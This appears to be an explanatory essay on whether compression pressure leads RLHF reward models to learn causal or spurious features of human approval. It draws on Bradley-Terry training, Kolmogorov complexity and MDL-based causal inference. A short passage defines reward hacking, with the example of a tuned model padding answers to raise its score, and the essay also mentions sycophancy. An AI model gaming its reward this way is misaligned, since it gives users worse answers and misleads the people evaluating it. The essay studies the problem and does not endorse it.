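# Does Compression Lead Reward Models to Causal or to Spurious Features?

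## Reward models, causal features and the argument from compression

A reward model is a neural network that takes a question and an answer and gives the answer a score. Developers train it on human preference judgements so that the score predicts which answers people will approve of. They then train a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, to produce answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It suits tasks where nobody can define a good answer in advance, but most people can pick the better of two.

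Longer answers often win such comparisons. A reward model trained on them may therefore give higher scores to longer answers, whether or not length influenced the verdicts. One idea from causal inference is that the true causal account of a body of data is also the shortest. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions, so perhaps training tends to avoid this mistake and produces a reward model that relies on whatever actually influences people's judgements. Testing that inference requires defining exactly what a reward model learns from, what counts as a cause, and what "short" means.

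### From pairs of answers to a score

A rater sees a prompt and two answers and picks one. Some early projects recorded eight degrees of preference, but training reduced even those to a winner and a loser, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The usual model of such choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden strength *p* greater than zero, and that answer *i* beats answer *j* with probability

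$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

Writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$, where the score *r* can be any number, and dividing top and bottom by the strength of answer *i*, turns this into

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The reward model supplies the scores. For a prompt *x*, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

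$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big).$$

If the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the gap of 1.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.82 for the rater's choice and a loss of 0.20. If the two scores are swapped, the loss rises to 1.70. Minimising the average loss is the same as maximising the probability that the model gives to the raters' choices.

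Developers rarely train a reward model from scratch. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design, in which developers take a language model that can already follow instructions, use it to turn the prompt and answer into a list of numbers, and add a small layer, usually linear, that maps those numbers to one score. The reward model therefore inherits many features of text that the language model had already learned, both relevant and irrelevant.

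The loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that adding any function of the prompt to every score would not change the fit. Under suitable assumptions, the data determine how much better one answer is than another to the same prompt, but they never determine the absolute scores.

A preference label also records which answer won but not why. Suppose a toy reward model gives *a* points for a correct answer and *b* points for every hundred words, and the correct answer in every training pair is a hundred words longer than the wrong one. The score gap is always *a* + *b*, so a model with *a* = 2 and *b* = 0 has the same loss as one with *a* = 0 and *b* = 2. If a short correct answer is then paired with a wrong one a hundred words longer, the first model scores the correct answer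 two points higher than the wrong one, while the second scores it two points lower. Real data are rarely this extreme, but *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) gives mathematics as a practical case, where checking an answer takes symbolic work and Bradley-Terry reward models instead rely on how detailed the solution is.

Once the reward model exists, developers tune a language model π to produce answers that score well:

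$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big).$$

The second term measures how far the tuned model's answers have drifted from those of the model it started as, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. InstructGPT, whose methods OpenAI later used for ChatGPT, was trained with 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for this tuning. RLHF is now one of several training stages. In the November 2026 version of his book, Lambert places it alongside training on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result and no reward model is needed. Reward models matter most for tasks without such a check, where their errors are also hardest to notice.

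### Causal and spurious features

Suppose raters compare answers to school physics questions, and the answers differ in correctness and length. Correct answers tend to be longer because they show their working, so both properties predict the rater's approval. A property is a *causal feature* if changing it alone would change the rater's approval, and a *spurious feature* if it predicts approval in the training data but changing it alone would make no difference. One could test whether length is causal or spurious by padding an answer without changing its physics and asking the same rater to judge it again.

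The definition depends on a "what if" question, and ordinary preference data do not contain the answer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe this using potential outcomes, a framework from medical and social statistics. In principle, each rater has a verdict on every possible pair of answers, but the dataset contains only the verdicts on pairs the rater saw.

Statistical adjustment is of limited help in separating causal features from spurious ones. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. A one-standard-deviation difference in the use of bold text was associated with 27.0% higher odds of winning when the analysis included no other formatting features. The figure fell to 19.0% when the analysis included headings, lists, emoji and code blocks,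 and to 11.0% when it also included length and several measures of language, on a slightly smaller set of votes. The estimate changes because these features tend to occur together. Length itself was associated with 8.3% higher odds in the fullest analysis, but Zilinskas and colleagues decline to call that a bias, since a longer answer may simply be more complete. Whether voters respond to length or to completeness cannot be determined from these votes. If they respond to completeness, length is a spurious feature and padding an answer would not win votes.

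Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, came closer to changing one thing at a time. They had a language model rewrite answers to strengthen a single feature, such as length or jargon, and then rewrite the results to undo the change, so that both versions contained artifacts of rewriting. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 such pairs, and reward models scored pairs made in the same way. This separately measures whether the feature affects people's judgments and whether the reward model relies on it. The rewriting is imperfect, since a more technical paragraph may also be less clear, but this is still much better evidence about causes than a correlation.

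### Approval and quality

Approval ought to track *quality*, which in the physics example we can take to be correctness. If raters check only the physics, their approval follows quality, and length is a spurious feature. Other raters may rate long answers higher because they find the length impressive. Padding an answer would then raise their approval without improving the physics, so length is a causal feature of their approval. A reward model that gives longer answers higher scores has correctly learned what these raters approve of.

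Some researchers distinguish causal from spurious features differently. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, define causal attributes as those that determine an answer's quality, such as factuality and relevance, and assume that length and formatting are spurious. Yang and colleagues likewise place length among the factors that do not cause the true reward. These definitions are useful for building a better reward model, but awkward for asking what a reward model can learn, because the labels record approval, and fitting them cannot separate a rater's taste for long answers from the same rater's concern for truth. Better instructions to raters won't reliably remove this difficulty. Lambert describes sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or flattering the user, as often reflecting something in people that labelling criteria fail to anticipate.

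*Reward hacking* means raising the score that a reward model gives without improving what the score was supposed to measure. One example is a language model that learns to pad its physics answers. Overfitting is a different failure, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. In reward hacking, the tuned model may keep getting better at earning the score, even on new prompts, while the score becomes a worse measure of the goal.

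A reward model may score padded answers higher either because it learned length as a spurious feature or because the raters preferred long answers. A tendency to learn causal features could protect only against the first. If the raters preferred long answers, even a perfect causal learner would reproduce that preference.

### What makes a description short

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has a very low Kolmogorov complexity because a one-line loop can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because it has no pattern that would allow a shorter program. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) uses Kolmogorov complexity to describe causal structure without relying on probability.

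Using Kolmogorov complexity to identify causes raises two difficulties. First, no algorithm can compute it in general, and *Identifying Causal Direction via Variational Bayesian Compression* (2025) adds that the complexity that matters is that of the underlying distribution, which is unknown because only samples are available. Second, the value depends on the programming language. Changing the language shifts every complexity by at most a fixed amount, which is negligible for very long objects but can reverse a ranking on a finite dataset. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) therefore treats the choice of language as one of the learner's assumptions, and a preference for simple functions as a substantive assumption about which models are good that needs defending like any other.

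In practice researchers work with *description length*, the number of bits needed to state a model plus the number needed to state the data with the model's help. In the form that Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use for predicting labels *y* from inputs *x*, the total for a model *p* is

$$L(p) + \sum_{(x,y)} -\log_2 p(y \mid x).$$

Encoding a thousand preference labels takes a thousand bits if nothing helps predict them. Suppose a rule predicts the winner correctly 90% of the time and assigns each prediction a probability of 90%. Encoding the labels then takes about 469 bits. If stating the rule takes another 100 bits, the total is 569, so the rule has compressed the data. The *minimum description length* (MDL) principle is to choose the model with the smallest total within a stated class.

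How many bits a rule takes depends on what the learner already has. "Prefer the correct answer" is a very long program if it must contain all of school physics, but it may be a short addition to a network that already represents physics. Marty and colleagues therefore let the number of bits a model takes depend on the learning algorithm, including its prior knowledge, and they suggest that pretraining makes complex solutions easier to reach. Since developers build reward models on pretrained language models, we cannot tell whether correctness or length is the simpler feature without examining what the pretrained model already represents.

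### Three kinds of compression pressure

The Bradley-Terry loss does not reward a model for being short. Wendong, Buchholz and Schölkopf (2025), in *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression*, make the general point by comparing two models that give the same output on every input. One stores a mechanism once and reuses it in each new context, while the other uses a single elaborate network for everything. Their prediction losses are identical because the loss counts the bits for the data but not the bits for the model. If training favours the compact model, something other than the loss must be the cause, and there are three candidates.

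**The implicit bias of training.** Neural networks tend to learn simple functions even when training doesn't explicitly reward simplicity, a tendency known as *simplicity bias*. Marty and colleagues go further and treat a trained network as if it minimised description length. They test this idealisation experimentally.

**An explicit penalty on complexity.** The commonest is weight decay, which pulls the network's weights towards zero at every update. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that this penalty can stand in for program length. The proof covers networks that apply the same layers in a loop, with weights restricted to multiples of a fixed step δ within a fixed range. Divide each weight by δ, raise its absolute value to a fixed power and add up the results. If *W*(*f*) is the smallest total with which any such network computes a function *f*,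 and *K*(*f*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of *f*, then

$$\frac{W(f)\,\log_2 K(f)}{K(f)} \to 1 \quad \text{as } K(f) \to \infty.$$

The theorem is about the best possible weights and does not show that training gets close to them. It also requires the loop, but an ordinary reward model processes an answer in a single pass through a fixed number of layers, so the result does not directly apply to it.

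**A limit on the information in a representation.** An *information bottleneck* penalises the amount of information that a network's internal summary of an answer keeps about that answer. Yang and colleagues include such a penalty by maximising $I(z;r) - \lambda I(h;z)$, where *I* measures the information two variables share, *z* is the summary, *r* is the reward signal and *h* is the language model's representation. The first term favours summaries that predict preference, while the second penalises what they keep of *h*, with $\lambda$ setting the strength of the penalty.

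A bottleneck and a complexity penalty can favour different features. Whether a physics answer is correct is one bit of information, but working it out may take a long program. An exact word count of up to a thousand takes as many as ten bits, but a short program can compute it. A bottleneck could therefore favour correctness where a complexity penalty favours length, so evidence about one kind of pressure does not transfer to another without further argument.

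### The argument in four steps

With these definitions the optimistic inference runs as follows.

1. The causal account of a body of data is the shortest account of it.
2. Trained neural networks approximate the shortest account of their training data.
3. Preference data meet the assumptions on which step 1 depends.
4. Therefore reward models learn the causal features of approval.

The case for step 1 starts from the idea that nature's mechanisms are independent of one another. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* defines two mechanisms as independent if knowing the shortest description of one does not help to shorten the description of the other. This idea is easier to apply to data from several *environments*, meaning sources with their own correlations. Wendong and colleagues use the example of health and sleep records from different countries. Suppose that health affects sleep in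 the same way everywhere and only the general level of health varies. A compressor can then encode the effect once and add each country's level of health. If it predicts health from sleep instead, the relation generally differs between countries, so it must encode each version separately.

The evidence for this step comes from proofs about causal direction and benchmarks where the true causes are known. But most of this work addresses which of two variables causes the other. With a reward model, the answer is known to come before the verdict, and the open question is which of the answer's many features affected the verdict. Wendong and colleagues also weaken the notion of cause. In their framework, it is a property of the program that compression selects, and need not match what an intervention would reveal.

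The relevant evidence for step 2 is theorems such as Musat's and experiments in which researchers plant a shortcut in a network's training data, so they know which feature is spurious.

Step 3 is about how people collect preferences. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar list sufficient conditions for inferring causes from observed choices. One is the absence of *confounders*, unobserved common causes that make two things vary together. Medical expertise can be a confounder if experts ask specialised questions, which draw answers full of jargon, and also happen to like jargon. Another condition is *overlap*, which means that every combination of relevant features has some chance of occurring. Answers that are both complete and succinct are rare, so there is little data on them. These conditions are not strictly necessary, and a compression argument may need somewhat different ones. Evidence on step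 3 comes from studies of real preference data and from experiments with deliberately confounded data.

Observations of finished reward models, and of the language models tuned on them, test the conclusion in step 4 directly. A result that contradicted the conclusion would show that the inference fails somewhere, but not where. A reward model that scores longer responses higher is evidence against the conclusion only if length did not influence the raters who supplied its labels, so a fair test has to measure the raters as well as the model.

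## What the theory says about compression and causal direction

Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, formalized the idea that the causal account of data is also the shortest. Their theory begins with individual objects, such as two texts, for which compression can show that a causal link exists but not which way it runs. To recover the direction, they add an unproven assumption about probability distributions.

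### The algorithmic Markov condition

If two students hand in essays with long passages in common, we suspect copying, because one description of both essays is much shorter than two separate descriptions. The *algorithmic mutual information* of two strings *x* and *y* measures this saving in bits:

$$I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) - K(x,y).$$

Here *K* is Kolmogorov complexity and *K*(*x*, *y*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs both strings. When the saving is large, Janzing and Schölkopf infer that one object influenced the other or that something else influenced both. A long match isn't enough. In one of their examples, two people each write down the same thousand binary digits, which are the digits of π. A short program prints them, so the strings contain little information to share, and the match doesn't suggest collusion.

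For larger collections, we can draw a graph with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and no loops. The *algorithmic Markov condition* concerns what helps to compress an object once we have the shortest description of its direct causes. Under the condition, nothing else in the collection helps, apart from things the object itself influences. Janzing and Schölkopf proved that this is equivalent to

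$$K(x_1,\dots,x_n) \overset{+}{=} \sum_{j} K(x_j \mid pa_j^*),$$

where $pa_j^*$ is the shortest description of the direct causes of $x_j$. The plus sign means "up to a constant that does not depend on the strings". The shortest description of the whole collection therefore explains how to make each object from its direct causes.

Janzing and Schölkopf also proved that the Markov condition holds whenever a short program computes each object from its direct causes and an extra input of its own, provided that these extra inputs share no information. Applying this result means assuming that the world works this way. The assumption about programs is fairly mild, since it amounts to saying that a computer could simulate any real causal process. The assumption that the inputs are independent is more demanding. Janzing and Schölkopf point out that it would be circular to defend it by arguing that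 any similarity between two mechanisms needs a causal explanation, because they derive that principle from the Markov condition. They instead take the independence of mechanisms as a first principle.

### Symmetry of information

With only two strings, the condition cannot distinguish cause from effect. If *x* causes *y*, the shortest description gives *x* first and then *y* with the help of *x*. If *y* causes *x*, the order is reversed. But a theorem known as the *symmetry of information* makes the two totals equal whatever the causal direction:

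$$K(x) + K(y \mid x^*) \overset{+}{=} K(x,y) \overset{+}{=} K(y) + K(x \mid y^*).$$

Suppose *x* takes 100 bits to describe, *y* takes 60, and they share 40. Describing *x* first takes 100 + 20 bits, and describing *y* first takes 60 + 60. Either order saves 40 bits.

The tie extends to all *Markov-equivalent* graphs, meaning graphs that imply the same independences. In the chain A → B → C, A and C are independent once we know B. The same is true in the reversed chain and in a graph where B causes both A and C, so we cannot use compression to distinguish these three. We can use it to rule out a graph where A and C both cause B, because only that graph makes A and C independent when we don't know B.

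A perfect compressor reduces two strings to the same total length whichever string it describes first, so the best compression of the data does not by itself reveal the cause.

### The postulate about causes and mechanisms

Janzing and Schölkopf break the tie by considering the probability distributions behind the data. Suppose a source emits values of *X*, and a machine receives each value and produces a value of *Y*. The distribution *P*(*X*) is a property of the source, while the *mechanism* *P*(*Y*|*X*), the chance of each *Y* given each *X*, is a property of the machine. If knowing one helps to describe the other, something must connect the designs of the source and the machine, perhaps an engineer who built both. Janzing and Schölkopf prefer causal hypotheses that do not need such a connection.

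They accept a causal graph only if separate descriptions of its mechanisms add up to the shortest description of the joint distribution, a postulate they credit to Lemeire and Dirkx. When *X* causes *Y*, this means that *P*(*X*) and *P*(*Y*|*X*) share no information. If no graph meets this condition, they suspect a hidden common cause, biased data selection or a causal loop.

*Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (Marx and Vreeken, 2021) illustrates the idea with the altitude and temperature of cities. Within one climate zone, the way altitude affects temperature does not depend on how many cities lie at each height. Lifting a city into the air would cool it, but turning on the heating in every house would not change its altitude.

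The rule for finding the cause takes two steps. If *X* causes *Y*, the postulate gives

$$K(P(X)) + K(P(Y|X)) \overset{+}{=} K(P(X,Y)).$$

The next step is a proved fact. Multiplying *P*(*Y*) by *P*(*X*|*Y*) also gives the joint distribution, so a program that outputs these two parts needs only a constant number of extra bits to output the joint distribution. The joint distribution therefore cannot cost more than the two parts together, and

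$$K(P(X)) + K(P(Y|X)) \overset{+}{\le} K(P(Y)) + K(P(X|Y)).$$

We can then compare the two totals and take the order with the smaller total as the causal one. The gap between the totals equals the information that the backward parts, *P*(*Y*) and *P*(*X*|*Y*), share. If they share none, the totals tie and the rule can't identify a direction. Janzing and Schölkopf proved that the backward total is at most twice the forward one, again up to a constant that depends on the programming language, because a program can compute each backward part from the joint distribution.

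### An example with a coin

Let *X* take the values 0 to 7 with arbitrary positive probabilities $p_0,\dots,p_7$. An exact probability could need infinitely many bits, so we state each one to 10 bits. Let *Y* be *X* plus the result of a fair coin flip, with heads counting as 1 and tails as 0.

The forward description needs only seven of the eight probabilities of *X*, because they sum to one. Specifying those seven takes 70 bits, and the instruction "add a fair coin" takes perhaps 10 more.

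To describe the backward direction, we first need the distribution of *Y*, which has nine possible values and therefore eight free probabilities. We then need the probability of each *X* given *Y*. If *Y* is 0, *X* must be 0, and if *Y* is 8, *X* must be 7. For each of the seven values in between, *X* is either *Y* or *Y* − 1, so we need one probability.

| Order of description | Distribution of the first variable | Mechanism for the second variable | Total for separate codes |
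|---|---|---|---|
| *X*, then *Y* | 7 numbers, 70 bits | coin rule, 10 bits | 80 bits |
| *Y*, then *X* | 8 numbers, 80 bits | 7 numbers, 70 bits | 150 bits |

The backward description is longer because it repeats itself. Suppose $p_0$ is 0.10 and $p_1$ is 0.30. Then *Y* is 0 with probability 0.05 and 1 with probability 0.20. When *Y* is 1, *X* is 1 with probability

$$P(X=1 \mid Y=1) = \frac{p_1}{p_0+p_1} = 0.75.$$

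These odds of three to one imply that $p_1$ is three times $p_0$. The other six backward numbers give the ratios between the remaining neighbouring probabilities in the same way. Because the eight probabilities sum to one, anyone who knows the coin rule can calculate the whole distribution of *Y* from the seven backward numbers.

The calculation also works in the other direction. From the distribution of *Y* we get $p_0 = 2 \times 0.05 = 0.10$, then $p_1 = 2 \times 0.20 - 0.10 = 0.30$, and so on up to $p_7$, which gives us all the backward odds. Ignoring rounding, the joint distribution contains only 80 bits, so the backward parts share 70 bits. A backward description that included the shared information only once would also take about 80 bits, so the asymmetry exists only because the rule counts each part's bits separately.

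Suppose instead that *Y* were the cause, and that the fifteen backward numbers were picked freely. For the result to look like *X* plus a fair coin, the coin would have to be fair at each of the eight values of *X*. That would take eight separate coincidences, each accurate to about one part in a thousand.

Janzing and Schölkopf give a similar example in which *X* is a switch with two equally likely settings, and *Y* follows a bell curve whose centre depends on the setting. Three numbers describe the distribution of *Y*: the midpoint between the two centres, the distance from the midpoint to each centre, and the width of the bells. The chance of each setting given *Y* follows an S-shaped curve with the same midpoint and a steepness that depends on the distance and width. If we change the S-curve without changing the distribution of *Y* to match, the joint distribution no longer consists of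 two bell curves. They reject *Y* → *X* solely because the S-curve and the distribution of *Y* depend on the same numbers, without needing to check whether *X* → *Y* is simpler.

The argument works only if the distribution is complicated. If all eight values of *X* in the coin example were equally likely, a few bits would describe *P*(*X*), and a few would also describe *P*(*Y*) and *P*(*X*|*Y*). Two descriptions cannot share more information than the shorter one contains, so the two orders would take almost the same number of bits.

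### From distributions to samples

The postulate is about the true distributions, which nobody has in practice. Methods based on minimum description length also count the bits needed to encode the sample. Adding those bits carelessly would bring back the symmetry of information, and the two causal directions would tie again.

Marx and Vreeken proved that a two-part code can avoid this. Their forward code describes *P*(*X*), then the *x* data given *P*(*X*), then *P*(*Y*|*X*), and finally the *y* data given *x* and *P*(*Y*|*X*). Its expected length is

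$$K(P(X)) + K(P(Y|X)) + H(X,Y)$$

up to a constant. *H* is the *entropy*, roughly the smallest average number of bits needed to record an outcome when the distribution is known. The proof adds the average cost of *x*, which is *H*(*X*), to the average cost of *y* given *x*, which is *H*(*Y*|*X*). The sum is the joint entropy *H*(*X*,*Y*), and the backward code arrives at the same joint entropy from the other side. The cost of the data therefore cancels, and only the difference between the models is left.

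In the coin example, suppose *X* has an entropy of 2.5 bits. The coin adds one bit, so each pair takes 3.5 bits to encode in either order. For a thousand pairs, the forward total is about 3,580 bits and the backward total about 3,650, so the gap is still 70 bits.

The theorem covers computable distributions with finitely many outcomes and rational probabilities. It shows that comparing two-part codes is equivalent, on average, to comparing the complexities in the postulate, but it gives no independent reason to believe the postulate. Its codes use the true distributions, which a practical method has to estimate. Janzing and Schölkopf had earlier doubted whether their condition justifies comparing two-part codes on finite samples, because the frequencies of the *x* values in a sample affect the estimate of *P*(*Y*|*X*) as well as that of *P*(*X*). How well practical methods cope with this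 has to be tested experimentally.

Marx and Vreeken also warn about codes that describe model and data jointly. Suppose the code may use the *y* data it has already sent when it describes *P*(*X*|*Y*). With enough data, the receiver can estimate *P*(*Y*) and needs only the coin rule to work out the seven backward numbers. That part of the description then takes about 10 bits instead of 70, and the backward total falls from 150 to about 90. The forward code gains nothing comparable, since the *x* data carry no information about the coin. The two totals then differ only by the length of a short rule. Marx and Vreeken conclude that a code for causal inference should describe each mechanism independently of the data on its input variable.

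This restriction weakens the case for expecting compression pressure to lead a learner to causes. A learner that compresses as well as it can will use any overlap between its parts, but the rule works only if the learner doesn't use that overlap. A reward model is even further from the theorem's setting. It predicts verdicts from answers and never has to describe the distribution of answers, so its training does not compare the two totals.

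### Additive noise and coincidence

The coin example is a simple case of an *additive noise model*, in which *Y* = *f*(*X*) + *E* and the noise *E* is independent of *X*. For most choices of the function *f*, the noise distribution and *P*(*X*), no model of this kind fits in the reverse direction. A well-known method therefore infers that *X* causes *Y* when the model fits only from *X* to *Y*.

Not every mechanism in nature adds noise in this way, but Janzing and Steudel (2009), in *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory*, defend the method without assuming that they all do. They prove that if *Y* causes *X* through some other kind of mechanism, and the data still fit an additive noise model from *X* to *Y*, then *P*(*Y*) and *P*(*X*|*Y*) must satisfy a differential equation. Given *P*(*X*|*Y*) and the slope of *f* at a single point, the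 equation determines the second derivative of log *p*(*y*). The first derivative of log *p*(*y*) at one point is then enough to determine the rest of *P*(*Y*). The mechanism *P*(*X*|*Y*) would therefore have to contain an almost complete description of the distribution of its own input.

They also proved a version for variables with *m* possible values, where *m* is prime and addition wraps around as on a clock:

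$$I(P(Y):P(X|Y)) \overset{+}{\ge} K(P(Y)) - 2\log_2 m.$$

If *m* is 11 and *P*(*Y*) takes 100 bits to describe, the two parts share at least 93 bits, up to the usual constant. The theorem requires every combination of *x* and *y* to have nonzero probability, so it does not cover the coin example, where *Y* can never be 5 when *X* is 1. The direct calculation showed the same kind of overlap in that example.

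The bound is useless when *P*(*Y*) is simple. If *X* and the noise are both Gaussian and *f* is linear, an additive noise model fits in both directions. Two numbers then describe *P*(*Y*), and knowing *P*(*X*|*Y*) doesn't shorten the description of either. The theory is also difficult to apply to real data. Janzing and Steudel extended their result to distributions that only nearly fit the model, but when the variables take a fixed number of values, the overlap they can establish grows only with the logarithm of the sample size. Coarsely binning a continuous variable can also create overlap in the true causal direction, because the binned mechanism depends partly on how *X* is distributed within each bin.

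They proved that the method goes wrong only if cause and mechanism are closely adjusted to each other. They conclude that this is unlikely by assuming that "nature chooses" the two independently.

### When nature does not choose independently

In *Flagpoles anyone?*, the philosopher Woodward (2022) defends this independence as an empirical feature of many systems, but accepts that nothing guarantees it everywhere. He relies on the same contrast as the example of health and sleep in different countries, where the true mechanism stays the same when conditions change and the backward one does not. In the coin example, suppose $p_0$ and $p_1$ both become 0.20. The coin rule remains correct, but the probability that *X* is 1 when *Y* is 1 falls from 0.75 to 0.50. Observing such a change gives fairly direct evidence of the causal direction. Working from a single distribution is riskier, as Woodward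 says, because one must infer how the mechanism would behave under unobserved changes.

Roulette wheels show the risk because they turn uneven inputs into nearly uniform outputs, so a method that takes the uniform variable as the cause would get the direction wrong. Woodward replies that a wheel does this for a very wide range of inputs and so isn't adjusted to any particular one. That is a good reply if the wheel has been observed under different conditions, but data from a single input distribution would not reveal this. The description-length rule should give a tie here rather than a wrong answer, since a uniform output shares almost no information with anything.

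Elliott and Lange, in *Running it up the flagpole to see if anyone salutes*, object that any link between independence and causal direction is contingent at best. They imagine a world in which two causally unrelated kinds of particle appear with correlated chances, and argue that the particles' effects would still run in the usual direction. The example involves two separate causes rather than a cause and its mechanism, and they allow that independence between a cause and its mechanism may be harder to violate. They also mainly dispute the claim that independence underlies causal direction, and grant that it might be excellent evidence of that direction. Such evidence is enough for an inference from data, provided that failures are rare.

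In some time series, description length does not reliably indicate which way time runs. Janzing and Schölkopf discuss series in which the same mechanism produces each value from the one before and the overall distribution stays constant. The mechanisms at successive steps are then identical, so they are as dependent as they can be. If the forward mechanism has only one stable distribution, it determines that distribution and therefore the backward mechanism too, so the backward mechanism's description is at most a constant longer than the forward mechanism's.

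One could instead claim only that our beliefs about the cause should be independent of our beliefs about the mechanism before we see any data. *Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason* (2021) notes that this independence breaks down after joint observations of cause and effect, which are the data we would want to use to infer causal direction.

A more useful response is to say when the postulate should hold. Janzing, Chaves and Schölkopf (2015), in *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law*, restate it for physical systems as the claim that an initial state shares no information with a mechanism if the state was prepared without using information about the mechanism. In their example, particles fly at an uneven wall, and their positions carry information about the wall's shape only after they bounce off it. This is still a postulate,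 but one can check its condition by asking where the inputs came from.

Preference data do not always meet that condition. The inputs are answers, and the mechanism is the raters' judgement. If the answers come from a language model that developers have already tuned on earlier ratings, they already carry information about the mechanism. Answers that raters tend to dislike will be scarce, so the distribution of answers will partly reflect the raters' tastes. Causation still runs from answer to verdict, but the data may lack the independence that was supposed to make the causal description the shortest one.

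## When the shortest description does not identify the cause

Even if causes and mechanisms are independent and the data are unlimited, the shortest description may not identify the cause. Both causal directions can fit the data equally well, and when one has a shorter description, that may depend on the language used to describe them.

### Equal fit in both directions

The best-known tie arises when every relationship is linear and every distribution Gaussian. Let *X* have mean zero and variance *s*, and let *Y* = *aX* + *E*, where *E* is independent noise with variance *t*. We get the same joint distribution if we draw *Y* first, with variance $a^2s+t$, and then set *X* = *bY* + *E*′, where

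$$b = \frac{as}{a^2s+t}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(E') = \frac{st}{a^2s+t}.$$

If *s* = 1, *t* = 16 and *a* = 1, then *Y* has variance 17, *b* = 1/17 and the backward noise has variance 16/17. Every dataset has the same probability under both models, so more data cannot distinguish them.

Counting the bits in the models does not identify the cause either, because the model in each direction has three numbers, a slope and two variances. In the earlier coin example, the backward numbers had to match one another in unlikely ways. Here, any backward slope and any two positive variances produce a Gaussian distribution, so the backward numbers do not have to match.

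Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, describe a cause that cannot be detected from the observed data. *X* and *Y* are each zero or one, and a hidden fair coin decides whether *Y* copies *X* or takes the opposite value. Changing *X* always changes *Y*, but their observed values are independent. Something similar would happen if half of all raters preferred long answers and the other half preferred short ones equally strongly. Length would causally affect every rater's approval, but it would not help a reward model predict votes without information about who was rating, so the shortest description of the votes would leave length out.

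### The choice of description language

Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, explain why a change of programming language shifts Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant. They number all the programming languages and build a universal machine that reads *e* zeros, a one, and then a program, which it runs in language number *e*. If a 500-bit program in that language prints some text, the universal machine can print the same text with 500 + *e* + 1 bits. The extra *e* + 1 bits identify the language, so their number is the same for every text.

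Kolmogorov expected complexities measured in different reasonable languages to differ by "hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands", which he considered close enough to speak of the complexity of *War and Peace*. But the causal direction in the coin example was shorter by only 70 bits, so which direction is shorter could depend on which reasonable language is used. For short sequences, the choice of language can completely determine which has the lower complexity. *LT^2C^2* (2013) points out that any given sequence has minimal complexity on some machine.

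*Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* concedes that equality up to a constant makes no sense for a few fixed strings, and leaves the threshold for dependence to the context, which includes background knowledge. For example, any two people's genomes share a great deal of information because both people are human. To find out whether two people are related, we have to measure what their genomes share beyond a general description of the human genome. Reward models built on different pretrained language models start with different background knowledge, so they may have different shortest descriptions of the same votes.

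Practical methods use restricted languages whose description lengths a computer can calculate, and these lengths can differ between languages by much more than a constant. Wendong and colleagues describe an extreme case, a language that represents every distribution as a table with one entry for each combination of values. With *d* variables, $2^m$ values for each variable and *n* bits for each probability, every table takes $n(2^m)^d$ bits. In the coin example, *X* has eight values and *Y* has nine, so the table for any distribution over them takes 720 bits at 10 bits per entry. When all models have the same description length, minimising the total description length selects the model that fits best, and compression adds no preference for any causal structure.

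Wendong and colleagues conjecture that a good restricted language ranks models in roughly the same order as a universal machine would. That is a sensible goal, but it is hard to check whether a language meets it, because no algorithm can compute the universal machine's ranking in general.

### What several environments add

Data from several environments can favour one direction even in the Gaussian case. Suppose the variance of *X* rises from 1 to 9 in a second environment and the rest of the forward mechanism stays the same.

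| Environment | Forward: variance of *X*, slope, noise variance | Backward: variance of *Y*, slope, noise variance |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 1, 16 | 17, 0.059, 0.94 |
| Second | 9, 1, 16 | 25, 0.36, 5.76 |

Only one number changes between the environments in the forward description, while all three change in the backward description, so describing both environments takes four numbers forward and six backward. But the two descriptions fit the data equally well. Someone who believed that *Y* causes *X* could say that all three numbers changed in the second environment, and no amount of data from these two environments would refute this.

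Wendong and colleagues make a more general version of the same argument. If we put no restrictions on the distributions and know nothing about what changed, then every mechanism may be different in a new environment, and data from it may reveal nothing about the old mechanisms. We can then identify the causal graph only up to Markov equivalence, however many environments we observe. Stronger results require ruling out some models in advance, which risks ruling out the true one.

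Montagna and Locatello (2026) use one such restriction in *Causal learning with the invariance principle*. They treat the observed variables as a function of independent noise terms, one per variable, and assume that this function stays the same in every environment while the noise distributions change. They also assume that there are no causal loops or hidden common causes, and that the function is invertible, so that the observed values determine the noise. Under these and some technical conditions, they prove that one base environment and two others are enough to identify the whole causal graph, regardless of the number of variables.

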